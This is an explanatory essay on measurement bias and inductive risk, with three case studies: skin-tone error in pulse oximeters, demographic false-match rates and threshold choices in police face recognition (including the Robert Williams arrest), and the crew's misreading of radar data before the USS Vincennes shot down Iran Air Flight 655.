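In an invented example, a patient's true saturation is 88%, low enough to worry a doctor. This corresponds to an R of 0.88, so the display should show 110 − (25 × 0.88) = 88%. If pigment in the patient's skin shifts the measured R to 0.72, the display shows 110 − (25 × 0.72) = 92%, which many doctors would accept. This four-point error is larger than the average effect of skin tone in the studies below, but on this line each drop of only 0.04 in R adds a point.

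### Why pigment doesn't cancel out

In theory, pigment should not affect the reading, because if it absorbs half the red light, it halves both the pulsing part and the steady part, and their ratio stays the same. Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*, using oximeters from English hospitals and from a National Health Service (NHS) scheme for Covid patients at home. They fed the devices artificial pulses of light through filters containing synthetic melanin, the pigment in skin. The filters did not raise the readings. With the darkest filter, two devices gave no reading, which is safer than a wrong one.

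But the simulator contained no blood. It made its pulses by varying the brightness of a lamp, so it could not reproduce effects that depend on how haemoglobin absorbs different wavelengths. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) describes one. The red light in an ordinary oximeter covers a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the light that gets past it has a slightly longer wavelength on average. At longer wavelengths, haemoglobin with oxygen and haemoglobin without it differ less in how much light they absorb, so R falls and the reading rises.

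Some support comes from an experiment on Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and light patches of skin. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) used these patches to compare dark and light skin at the same blood oxygen level. The red signal responded less in dark skin when the animals' oxygen fell. The physics is not settled, though. Narayana Swamy and colleagues suggest that melanin may also scatter light and lengthen its path through the tissue, which would lower R as well.

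On either explanation, no single line can be right for everyone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked manufacturers to include at least two volunteers with dark skin, or 15% of the group, whichever is larger. Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the people in a typical calibration group have light skin. They point out that recruiting different volunteers would only change who gets the inaccurate readings. In the invented example, a line fitted entirely to people with the darker skin would be 106 − 25R, which gives them the correct reading of 88% when R is 0.72. A light-skinned patient with the same saturation and an R of 0.88 would get a reading of 84%, and perhaps treatment they didn't need.

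### Comparing the readings with blood

Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. The problem drew much wider attention in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a short study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They searched hospital records for oximeter readings and arterial blood tests taken from the same patient within ten minutes of each other. They counted a case as hidden low oxygen, or "occult hypoxemia", if the oximeter showed 92% to 96% while the blood test showed less than 88%.

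At the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, some patients receiving oxygen had blood tests alongside oximeter readings of 92–96%. The tests found low oxygen that the oximeter had missed in 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed these figures. In records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the rates were higher, at 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients, but the ratio was similar. These percentages cover only readings of 92–96%, so they do not mean that oximeters miss low oxygen in 12% or 17% of all Black patients.

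The study had weaknesses. It used race as a crude stand-in for skin pigment, and a very ill patient's oxygen level can change in the ten minutes allowed between the oximeter reading and the blood test. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* adds that Sjoding and colleagues pooled devices from several manufacturers, so their results cannot show which models are inaccurate.

Later research has mostly found a gap in the same direction, though its size varies a lot. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates of hidden low oxygen were 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found hidden low oxygen more often in Black than in white US veterans on general wards, so the problem also occurs outside intensive care. But *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy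 of the estimation*, a systematic review, rated 28 of 44 studies as having a high risk of bias.

Some studies found much smaller differences, or none. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* pooled earlier results and found that oximeters read an average of 1.27 points too high on dark skin and 0.70 points too high on light skin. A study of 400 hospital patients in Australia and New Zealand found no effect of skin tone, though its researchers judged skin tone subjectively.

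*Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) summarises the EquiOx study, which used an instrument to measure the skin pigment of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. The typical oximeter reading was 1.7 points too low. Skin tone accounted for a difference of only half a point, with higher readings for dark skin than for light, so readings for dark skin were slightly more accurate on average. However, about a fifth of all readings were too high, and these were more common in patients with dark skin. Hendrickson, who presented the results, told the American College of Cardiology that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers used for validation. The people used to test an oximeter can therefore differ from the people who depend on it in more than skin colour.

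### How one point becomes many missed cases

The most informative study so far, from England, is *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five of the models that the NHS had given to Covid patients at home. They used them on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer, and took a blood sample immediately after the readings. This gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements. At the same blood oxygen level, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model.

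The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues compared readings from five models with blood tests. When the blood test showed a true saturation of 92% or below, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% across the models for light skin, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. With the worst model, a dark-skinned patient whose oxygen was this low was more likely than not to get a reading above the NHS threshold.

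A small shift can have this effect because oximeter readings scatter widely around the true value, so the shift moves many more of them across a fixed threshold. Benner and colleagues worked through an example using pooled results from other studies. Readings were too high by an average of 1.16 points for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.48, and 0.44 points for white patients, with a standard deviation of 3.80. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value behind a displayed 94% is below 88% about 14% of the time for Black patients and 7% of the time for white patients. If only the average error differed, the figure for Black patients would be about 10%, so the wider scatter also contributes to the gap.

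Light-skinned patients got more false alarms in the English study. The usual measure of accuracy, root-mean-square error, combines the average error with the scatter, and it showed no clear pattern by skin tone. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that its oximeter is about equally accurate for everyone even if it misses far more emergencies in one group. Equal error is not enough here, because a missed emergency is usually much more harmful to a Covid patient at home than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

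The harm these misses have done is harder to establish. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with hidden low oxygen do worse than those without it, but too little evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in the harm. Some administrative consequences are easier to trace. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for oxygen at home when saturation is below 88% and accepts oximeter readings as proof. A patient whose true level is 87% but whose oximeter reads two points high would not qualify on that reading.

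The error may also affect diagnoses of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which people repeatedly stop breathing properly at night. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, among breathing events detected by airflow, oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer in Black participants than in white participants. This is weaker evidence of oximeter error than a blood test would provide, because oxygen levels might actually fall less in some people during these events.

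### Why anyone could find the fault

Colour film once had a similar problem. In *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009), Lorna Roth describes how Kodak supplied photo laboratories with reference cards showing a woman, nicknamed Shirley. Technicians used her skin to judge the colour balance of their prints. For decades the women on the cards were white, and darker faces often came out with little detail. Kodak improved its film partly because makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that their products photographed badly. In the 1990s it introduced a card with Black, Asian and white women.

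Anyone who knew the person in a photograph could see that the film had failed, but nobody can tell from an oximeter's display that 92% should be 88%. A second oximeter may not reveal the error, because its light has to pass through the same skin. All five models in the English study erred in the same direction, so agreement between them would not have shown that their readings were accurate. An arterial blood test avoids the problem because the laboratory analyses the blood outside the body. It is the kind of independent check that Hacking relied on in his argument about microscopes.

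Such checks are rare in ordinary care, because drawing blood from an artery often hurts and gives a value for only one moment. Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which only 1.1% of emergency patients with chronic lung disease had the test. Researchers found the pattern by comparing thousands of paired measurements, but a nurse with one reading from one patient usually can't tell that it is wrong.

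### Better tests and better light

Engineers can try to reduce the error because researchers can measure it. Benner and colleagues propose replacing the usual light sources with ones that emit a single wavelength, such as laser diodes, so that melanin could not shift the mix of wavelengths. They calculate that this would cut hidden low oxygen by 83% in Black patients and by 65% in white patients, who have melanin too. These figures are rough, because they come from a straight line drawn through two group averages and extended to skin with no melanin. The manufacturer Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for a new processor that it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

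Regulators can also demand better testing. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires data from only ten people and sets no requirements for skin tone. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), would have manufacturers test at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones, take 20 to 24 paired measurements from each, and report both the overall error and how the average error varies with pigment. MedTech Dive reports that the agency also wants manufacturers to check models already on sale, and plans to list online the models labelled as performing comparably across skin tones. The FDA expects some existing models to pass without significant changes.

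The guidance is still a draft, and it would not be binding even in final form. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal year 2027. Martin and colleagues also think its limits may be too loose. In the range of saturations they studied, the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a slightly wider span of skin tones than they compared. That is as large as the difference they found in the worst of their five models.

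## Face recognition in police searches

When police have a photograph of an unknown suspect, they can use software to compare the face with millions of stored pictures and find possible matches. The software scores how similar two faces are, and the score does not depend on what the user believes. But someone has to choose how high a score must be to count as a possible match, and that choice affects how many innocent people come under suspicion. Because the software makes more errors on some faces than on others, the choice also affects which people those are.

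### From a face to a list of candidates

The software finds the face in the picture, aligns it and feeds it to a neural network, which converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Engineers train the network on many photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Most of the numbers don't correspond to a simple feature such as the width of a nose.

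The software then turns two templates into a similarity score. Companies keep their exact methods secret, but a common approach treats each template as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Real templates usually contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose one photo of a woman gives (2, 1, 2), another photo of her gives (2, 2, 1), and a photo of a stranger gives (1, −2, 2). Each arrow has a length of 3. The two photos of the woman score 8/9, or 0.89, while her first photo and the stranger's score 4/9, or 0.44. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the first pair and reject the second.

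A face recognition score means little without the scale of the algorithm that produced it. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's algorithm gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and another's gave it 0.4118. Each score indicated a strong match on its own scale, but two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs.

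In a police search, the software compares one picture, the probe, with every picture in a database and sorts the results by score. If it is set to list a fixed number of top candidates, it always returns somebody, however low the scores are. It can instead list only candidates who score above a threshold, and sometimes there are none. Grother writes that the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy".

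### Why the size of the database matters

Suppose a system makes one false match in every 100,000 comparisons between different people. That sounds accurate, but a search of 10 million faces involves 10 million comparisons, so on average it returns

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

false candidates. If the person the police want is in the database and the software finds them, about one candidate in 101 is right. If that person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. Detroit's police now have to attach a warning about this to search results. Its wording, set out in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), is that a result "will always be false" when the suspect has no photo in the database.

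If a database holds *N* faces and the false match rate is *f*, the chance that a search returns at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is close to *Nf* when *Nf* is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats, using a system with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has about a one in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day will produce about five false alarms.

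The owner of a growing database can raise the threshold to limit false matches, but the system will then miss more of the people it should find. The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons. Grother notes that some algorithms keep their false positive rate roughly constant as the database grows.

### Who gets falsely matched

The calculation above used the same false match rate for everyone, but in 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. According to Grother's summary of the study, false matches were more common for women, East Asian and African people, and the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms.

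NIST has kept testing since then. Its *FRTE Demographics*, with a results table updated in March 2025, explains that false positives vary between groups even when the photographs are good, because an algorithm can give systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. This can happen if the training images included too few people from the first group. As with the oximeters, a shift in the scores can push many more cases across a fixed threshold.

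Grother's talk includes results for a 2023 algorithm with a threshold chosen to give about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Other algorithms do better. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the disparity depends partly on how developers build the software.

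The make-up of the database also matters. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000 and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of one in 10 million. If police run 1,000 searches for suspects from each group, and the system confuses people only with members of their own group, police can expect about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. The first group makes up a fifth of the database but gets 96% of the false matches.

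### The threshold British police raised and lowered

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 face searches a month, typically with pictures from CCTV, phones, doorbells or social media. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the software.

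The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them in a database containing about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white groups. The database included a picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, and with no threshold, the top candidate was the right person in all but three of them. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no picture of the volunteer, so any candidate returned was wrong.

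The results depended heavily on the threshold. In the table below, the second column gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The other columns give the share that returned someone else when the person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
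| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman who was not in it. At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software became more uneven at finding volunteers who were in the database. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. A threshold of 0.85 kept both gaps fairly small, and the share of people found was only 1.6 percentage points lower than at 0.8.

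A false match harms the person in the database, not the unknown person in the probe image, and most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. The NPL therefore also calculated who would come up if the demographic mix of the probes followed police arrest figures, using a threshold of 0.7 and the same balanced set of custody images. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the false top candidates. The NPL also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who comes up more than the algorithm's bias does.

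These figures probably understate false matches in practice. The test photographs were generally sharp, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the one tested. If false matches grew as the earlier formula predicts, the 0.2% rate at 0.85 would rise to roughly one search in five. Not all algorithms follow the formula, so the true rate could be quite different.

Police chiefs learned of the NPL's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the report in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what happened in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That month, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective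 tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many good leads the police lost, because the reported percentages do not separate correct matches from wrong ones. In the NPL's test, even raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct matches by only 8 percentage points. If real probes had behaved like the test photographs, most of the results that disappeared would have been wrong. Real probes are often worse, so the police probably lost a larger share of correct matches than the test suggests.

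The reversal was a clear case of inductive risk. The council had to weigh missed suspects against innocent people drawn into investigations, and it decided that missed suspects mattered more. That judgement could be defensible in a murder investigation but poor in one about a stolen bicycle. The public could not examine it, because the Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office does say that the operational setting finds a person who is in the database in more than 99% of searches. In the NPL's test, that rate required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

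The Home Office replied that search results are intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine every possible match and look for corroboration before anyone acts on it. The police reissued their training and guidance, while the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. By November 2025, according to the documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. DIGIT reported that police and crime commissioners said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", and nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

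Outside scrutiny was weak. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Scrutiny is also weak for live cameras that scan passers-by, which use different software. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that some of these systems use a threshold of 0.6, although the NPL recommends 0.64, and that police can lower thresholds without a judge's approval.

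### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police had surveillance images of him, which Metro Times describes as two blurry photos. Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score when compared with a photo of a different person.

*Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) recounts that the search pointed to the driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills. The search was causally independent in the sense that no officer's opinion of Williams could have raised his score, but it also made him a suspect.

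The police then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up. The person who picked him out had not seen the thief in the store, only the surveillance video. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, and a person comparing his picture with the same video was likely to notice the same resemblance. The line-up therefore added little evidence to the search result, just as a second oximeter on the same finger adds little to the first.

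A magistrate issued a warrant for Williams's arrest. In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which later represented Williams, alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving things out of the application. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded detention centre, where he slept on a cement floor. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a comment on the police's faith in the software: "They thought this was some type of magic".

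Williams sued in 2021. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, without admitting liability. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the agreement for four years. The new rules deal with most of the steps that failed:

- Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, which would rule out a case like the Shinola theft.
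- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead, and the report must describe any flaws in the probe image.
- The report must give the number of other photos of the candidate in the database. If there are several and only one came up, that is a reason for doubt.
- Police need independent evidence against a person before putting them in a photo line-up, and a search result does not count.
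- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up. An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect presents the pictures one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
- A search result and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest.

The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches, going back to 2017. These rules increase the amount of other evidence police need before they act on a match, but don't change the software's threshold.

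### When a lead becomes an arrest

Defenders of face searches make two main arguments. The first is that the problem lies with old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the program the NPL tested dates from 2020 and has since been updated several times by its maker. The NPL also tested the Home Office's intended replacement, made by Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, the replacement found everyone who was in the database and made no false matches for any group. In its own account of its results, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it also came first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots and was in the top tier for fairness in false positives.

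This is good evidence that large demographic gaps are avoidable, and it makes continued use of the older software hard to justify. It is weaker evidence about how well the software handles blurry pictures. Grother says that a leading recent algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Investigators often can't know whether the person is in the database, because they don't yet know who the person is.

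The other argument is that a match is only a tip. Detroit's police made this argument in a statement quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. They said that after Williams's arrest they had adopted a policy that required three sign-offs and allowed a match to be used only as a tip. A tip can be useful even if it is usually wrong, provided that checking it takes little work and does no harm. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on what officers do with the tip.

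In several cases police did too little to check a face recognition match before an arrest. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. She was held for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The policy of treating matches as tips did not prevent her arrest. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Accounts of how long she spent in jail differ.

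The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at more than a dozen. These counts are small, but they include only the cases that somebody discovered. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches led to arrests.

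Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Grother reports that algorithms are now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. People may still be better at ruling someone out, for example by spotting a small feature in only one of the images. But a reviewer who sees only the top candidates is looking at people the software chose because they resemble the suspect, and may also be prone to automation bias. An alibi, phone records or DNA would be a much better check because none of them depends on what the suspect looks like.

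Requiring such evidence seems to reduce how often police use the tool. Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Some of the searches the department no longer runs might have solved crimes.

American courts are now considering whether police are liable when officers act on a face match without checking it. In a case against police in Reno, Nevada, liability may depend on how well the department trained its officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets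 Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Vizcay Osorio alleges that the detective's department allowed matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from being sued personally.

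## Iran Air Flight 655 and the radar of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's radar tracked it correctly throughout, but the crew believed that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Several trained people had misreported a correct number, unlike a nurse who is misled by a faulty oximeter.

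Most of the evidence comes from the US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's computers, which had recorded the aircraft's position, speed and altitude second by second. The navy may have been lenient about blame when judging its own officers, but the tapes are more trustworthy because they contradict its own crew's testimony.

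### Seven minutes

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that connected a powerful radar to computers and displays. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had reasons to expect trouble. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airliners, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

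That morning, according to Fogarty, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, later wrote that these may have been only warning shots, as Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports. At 10:13 local time the *Vincennes* and another frigate opened fire on the boats. During the fight the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters. Fogarty gives the following sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

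- 10:17: Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The radar picked it up 47 miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown – assumed enemy".
- 10:19: The ship sent its first warning, on a military distress frequency. Warnings on the civilian distress frequency began a minute later. The pilot answered none of them and, in Fogarty's view, was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening.
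- 10:20: The identification supervisor reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen. One of the ship's two main guns jammed.
- 10:21: The ship told the regional commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told it to give a warning first. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.
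- 10:22: The aircraft came within 20 miles. Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar.
- 10:23: With the aircraft about 15 miles away, reports that it was descending began to reach Rogers.
- 10:24: Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into the minute. At about the same time the pilot made a routine report that he was passing 12,000 feet. The first of two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key.

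The ship's movement and controls also made the crew's work harder. The *Vincennes* turned hard at 30 knots to aim its working gun at the boats, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor. The tapes show that one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance beam for the missiles, because a colleague had not completed the authorisation.

### The tapes and the crew's account

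The ship sent its superiors a written report later that day. It differed from the tapes on every item below.

| | Ship's tapes | Ship's written report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet at launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Military transponder code | None from this aircraft | 1100, associated with F-14s |
| Other transponder code | 6760 | 6675 |

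Two separate methods support the taped altitude. The radar measured it from outside, while the airliner's transponder transmitted a reading from onboard instruments. Both readings rose steadily until the missiles hit, and people on the *Sides* also remembered the aircraft climbing. A fault in the radar could not have altered the airliner's instruments, so the two readings agree in the way Hacking valued in microscopes.

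Some of the crew read the correct altitudes aloud in successive radio warnings, giving 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, which matched the tapes. In two of these warnings, they called the aircraft an Iranian fighter. The crew was also partly right about its speed, since the airliner was accelerating, as aircraft do after take-off. Its speed rose from 232 knots at 44 miles to 385 knots when the Vincennes launched its missiles.

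The airliner descended through 7,800 feet only after the missiles hit it. Fogarty concluded that one Vincennes crew member who remembered this figure was recalling the altitude 33 seconds after impact, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Several others remembered about 7,000 or 8,000 feet, but their agreement is weak evidence because they had been listening to one another and at least one said he had heard the figure after the shot.

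### Why the crew saw a descending fighter

The F-14 label probably began with a transponder reply from another aircraft. A transponder answers a radio query with a code, and the supervisor reported a type of code, Mode II, that only military aircraft use. The ship's main system matched each reply to a particular aircraft and never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. But the supervisor was using a separate read-out, which picked up replies from whatever area he had set. He left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, especially as the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far.

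Nobody established which aircraft it was, but this explanation fits the evidence well. It accounts for the label "F-14" without assuming a fault in the radar, though it does not explain why people said the aircraft was descending.

A reused track number might explain the mistaken report that the airliner was descending. The *Vincennes* had first numbered the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* was tracking it as 4131. When the ships shared their data, the computers kept 4131. A British warship then gave the number 4474 to an American aircraft about 110 miles away. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American aircraft but not of the airliner.

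The tapes give this account some support. At about 10:22 an operator on the *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, and its speed was 448 knots, very close to the 445 in the ship's written report. Fogarty concluded that no track mix-up had occurred, because the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but someone could still have asked about the old number. However, the system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, probably before the main series of descent reports began, so the reused number could explain one false answer better than it explains the whole series.

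Most of those reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out updates on an internal voice circuit. Fogarty suggests that listeners may have mistaken the ranges he read out for altitudes, or that he may have confused the two himself. As the airliner approached, its range fell through 11, 10 and 9 miles, numbers that could also be heard as altitudes in thousands of feet. The coordinator later recalled that the airliner was at 10,000 feet and 10 miles away when the ship fired its missiles. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship taped does not include the internal one.

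Fogarty also asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch between the tapes and the testimony. Drawing on their advice, he proposed "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious attempt "to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Once the coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, he may have distorted the data to match. This resembles confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. But the altitude on the coordinator's read-out was not ambiguous, so scenario fulfillment is the stronger claim that expectation can override even a clear number.

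On the *Sides*, Carlson saw the same aircraft at about 11,000 feet and judged it harmless because it was not going to pass close to his ship, it gave off no fighter signals, and he did not think F-14s were much of a threat to ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he also thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. So the data did not have to be interpreted as an attack. But the *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and was not fighting gunboats, so comparing the two ships can't separate the effect of expectation from that of stress.

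Carlson also kept his assessment to himself. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than he had. The radar was better, but the people using it understood the aircraft less well than he did.

### A correct number in the wrong place

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that the operators had been blamed rather than Aegis. That was right about the radar, but the rest of the system deserved some of the blame. Rogers and his senior officers looked mainly at four large screens, which could show each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on smaller read-outs at individual consoles, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to compare readings taken a few seconds apart.

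Rogers kept his screen on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent threat, and relied on his air-warfare adviser for news of the aircraft. The adviser repeated the coordinator's reports without checking the read-out in front of him. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Bad design doesn't fully excuse this, since the altitude shown was above 12,000 feet in the last half-minute and a single glance would have ruled out 7,800. Still, the system showed the false label "F-14" to everyone at the large screens, while individuals had to look up the altitude themselves.

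The large screen also made the airliner look further off course than it was. The airway was 20 miles wide, but Fogarty found that the screen showed it as a single line. The airliner was less than four miles from the centre, well inside the airway. Rogers thought its distance from the centre line was suspicious, because the commercial aircraft he had seen usually kept to that line.

The label "assumed enemy" came earlier, from standing orders that told crews to apply it to every aircraft coming from Iran. The operator who entered it would have done the same for any airliner from Bandar Abbas. The radar accurately showed the aircraft's position and movement, but operators could not use it to correct the label because it gave them no way to tell a large aircraft from a small one, which was the information that mattered most.

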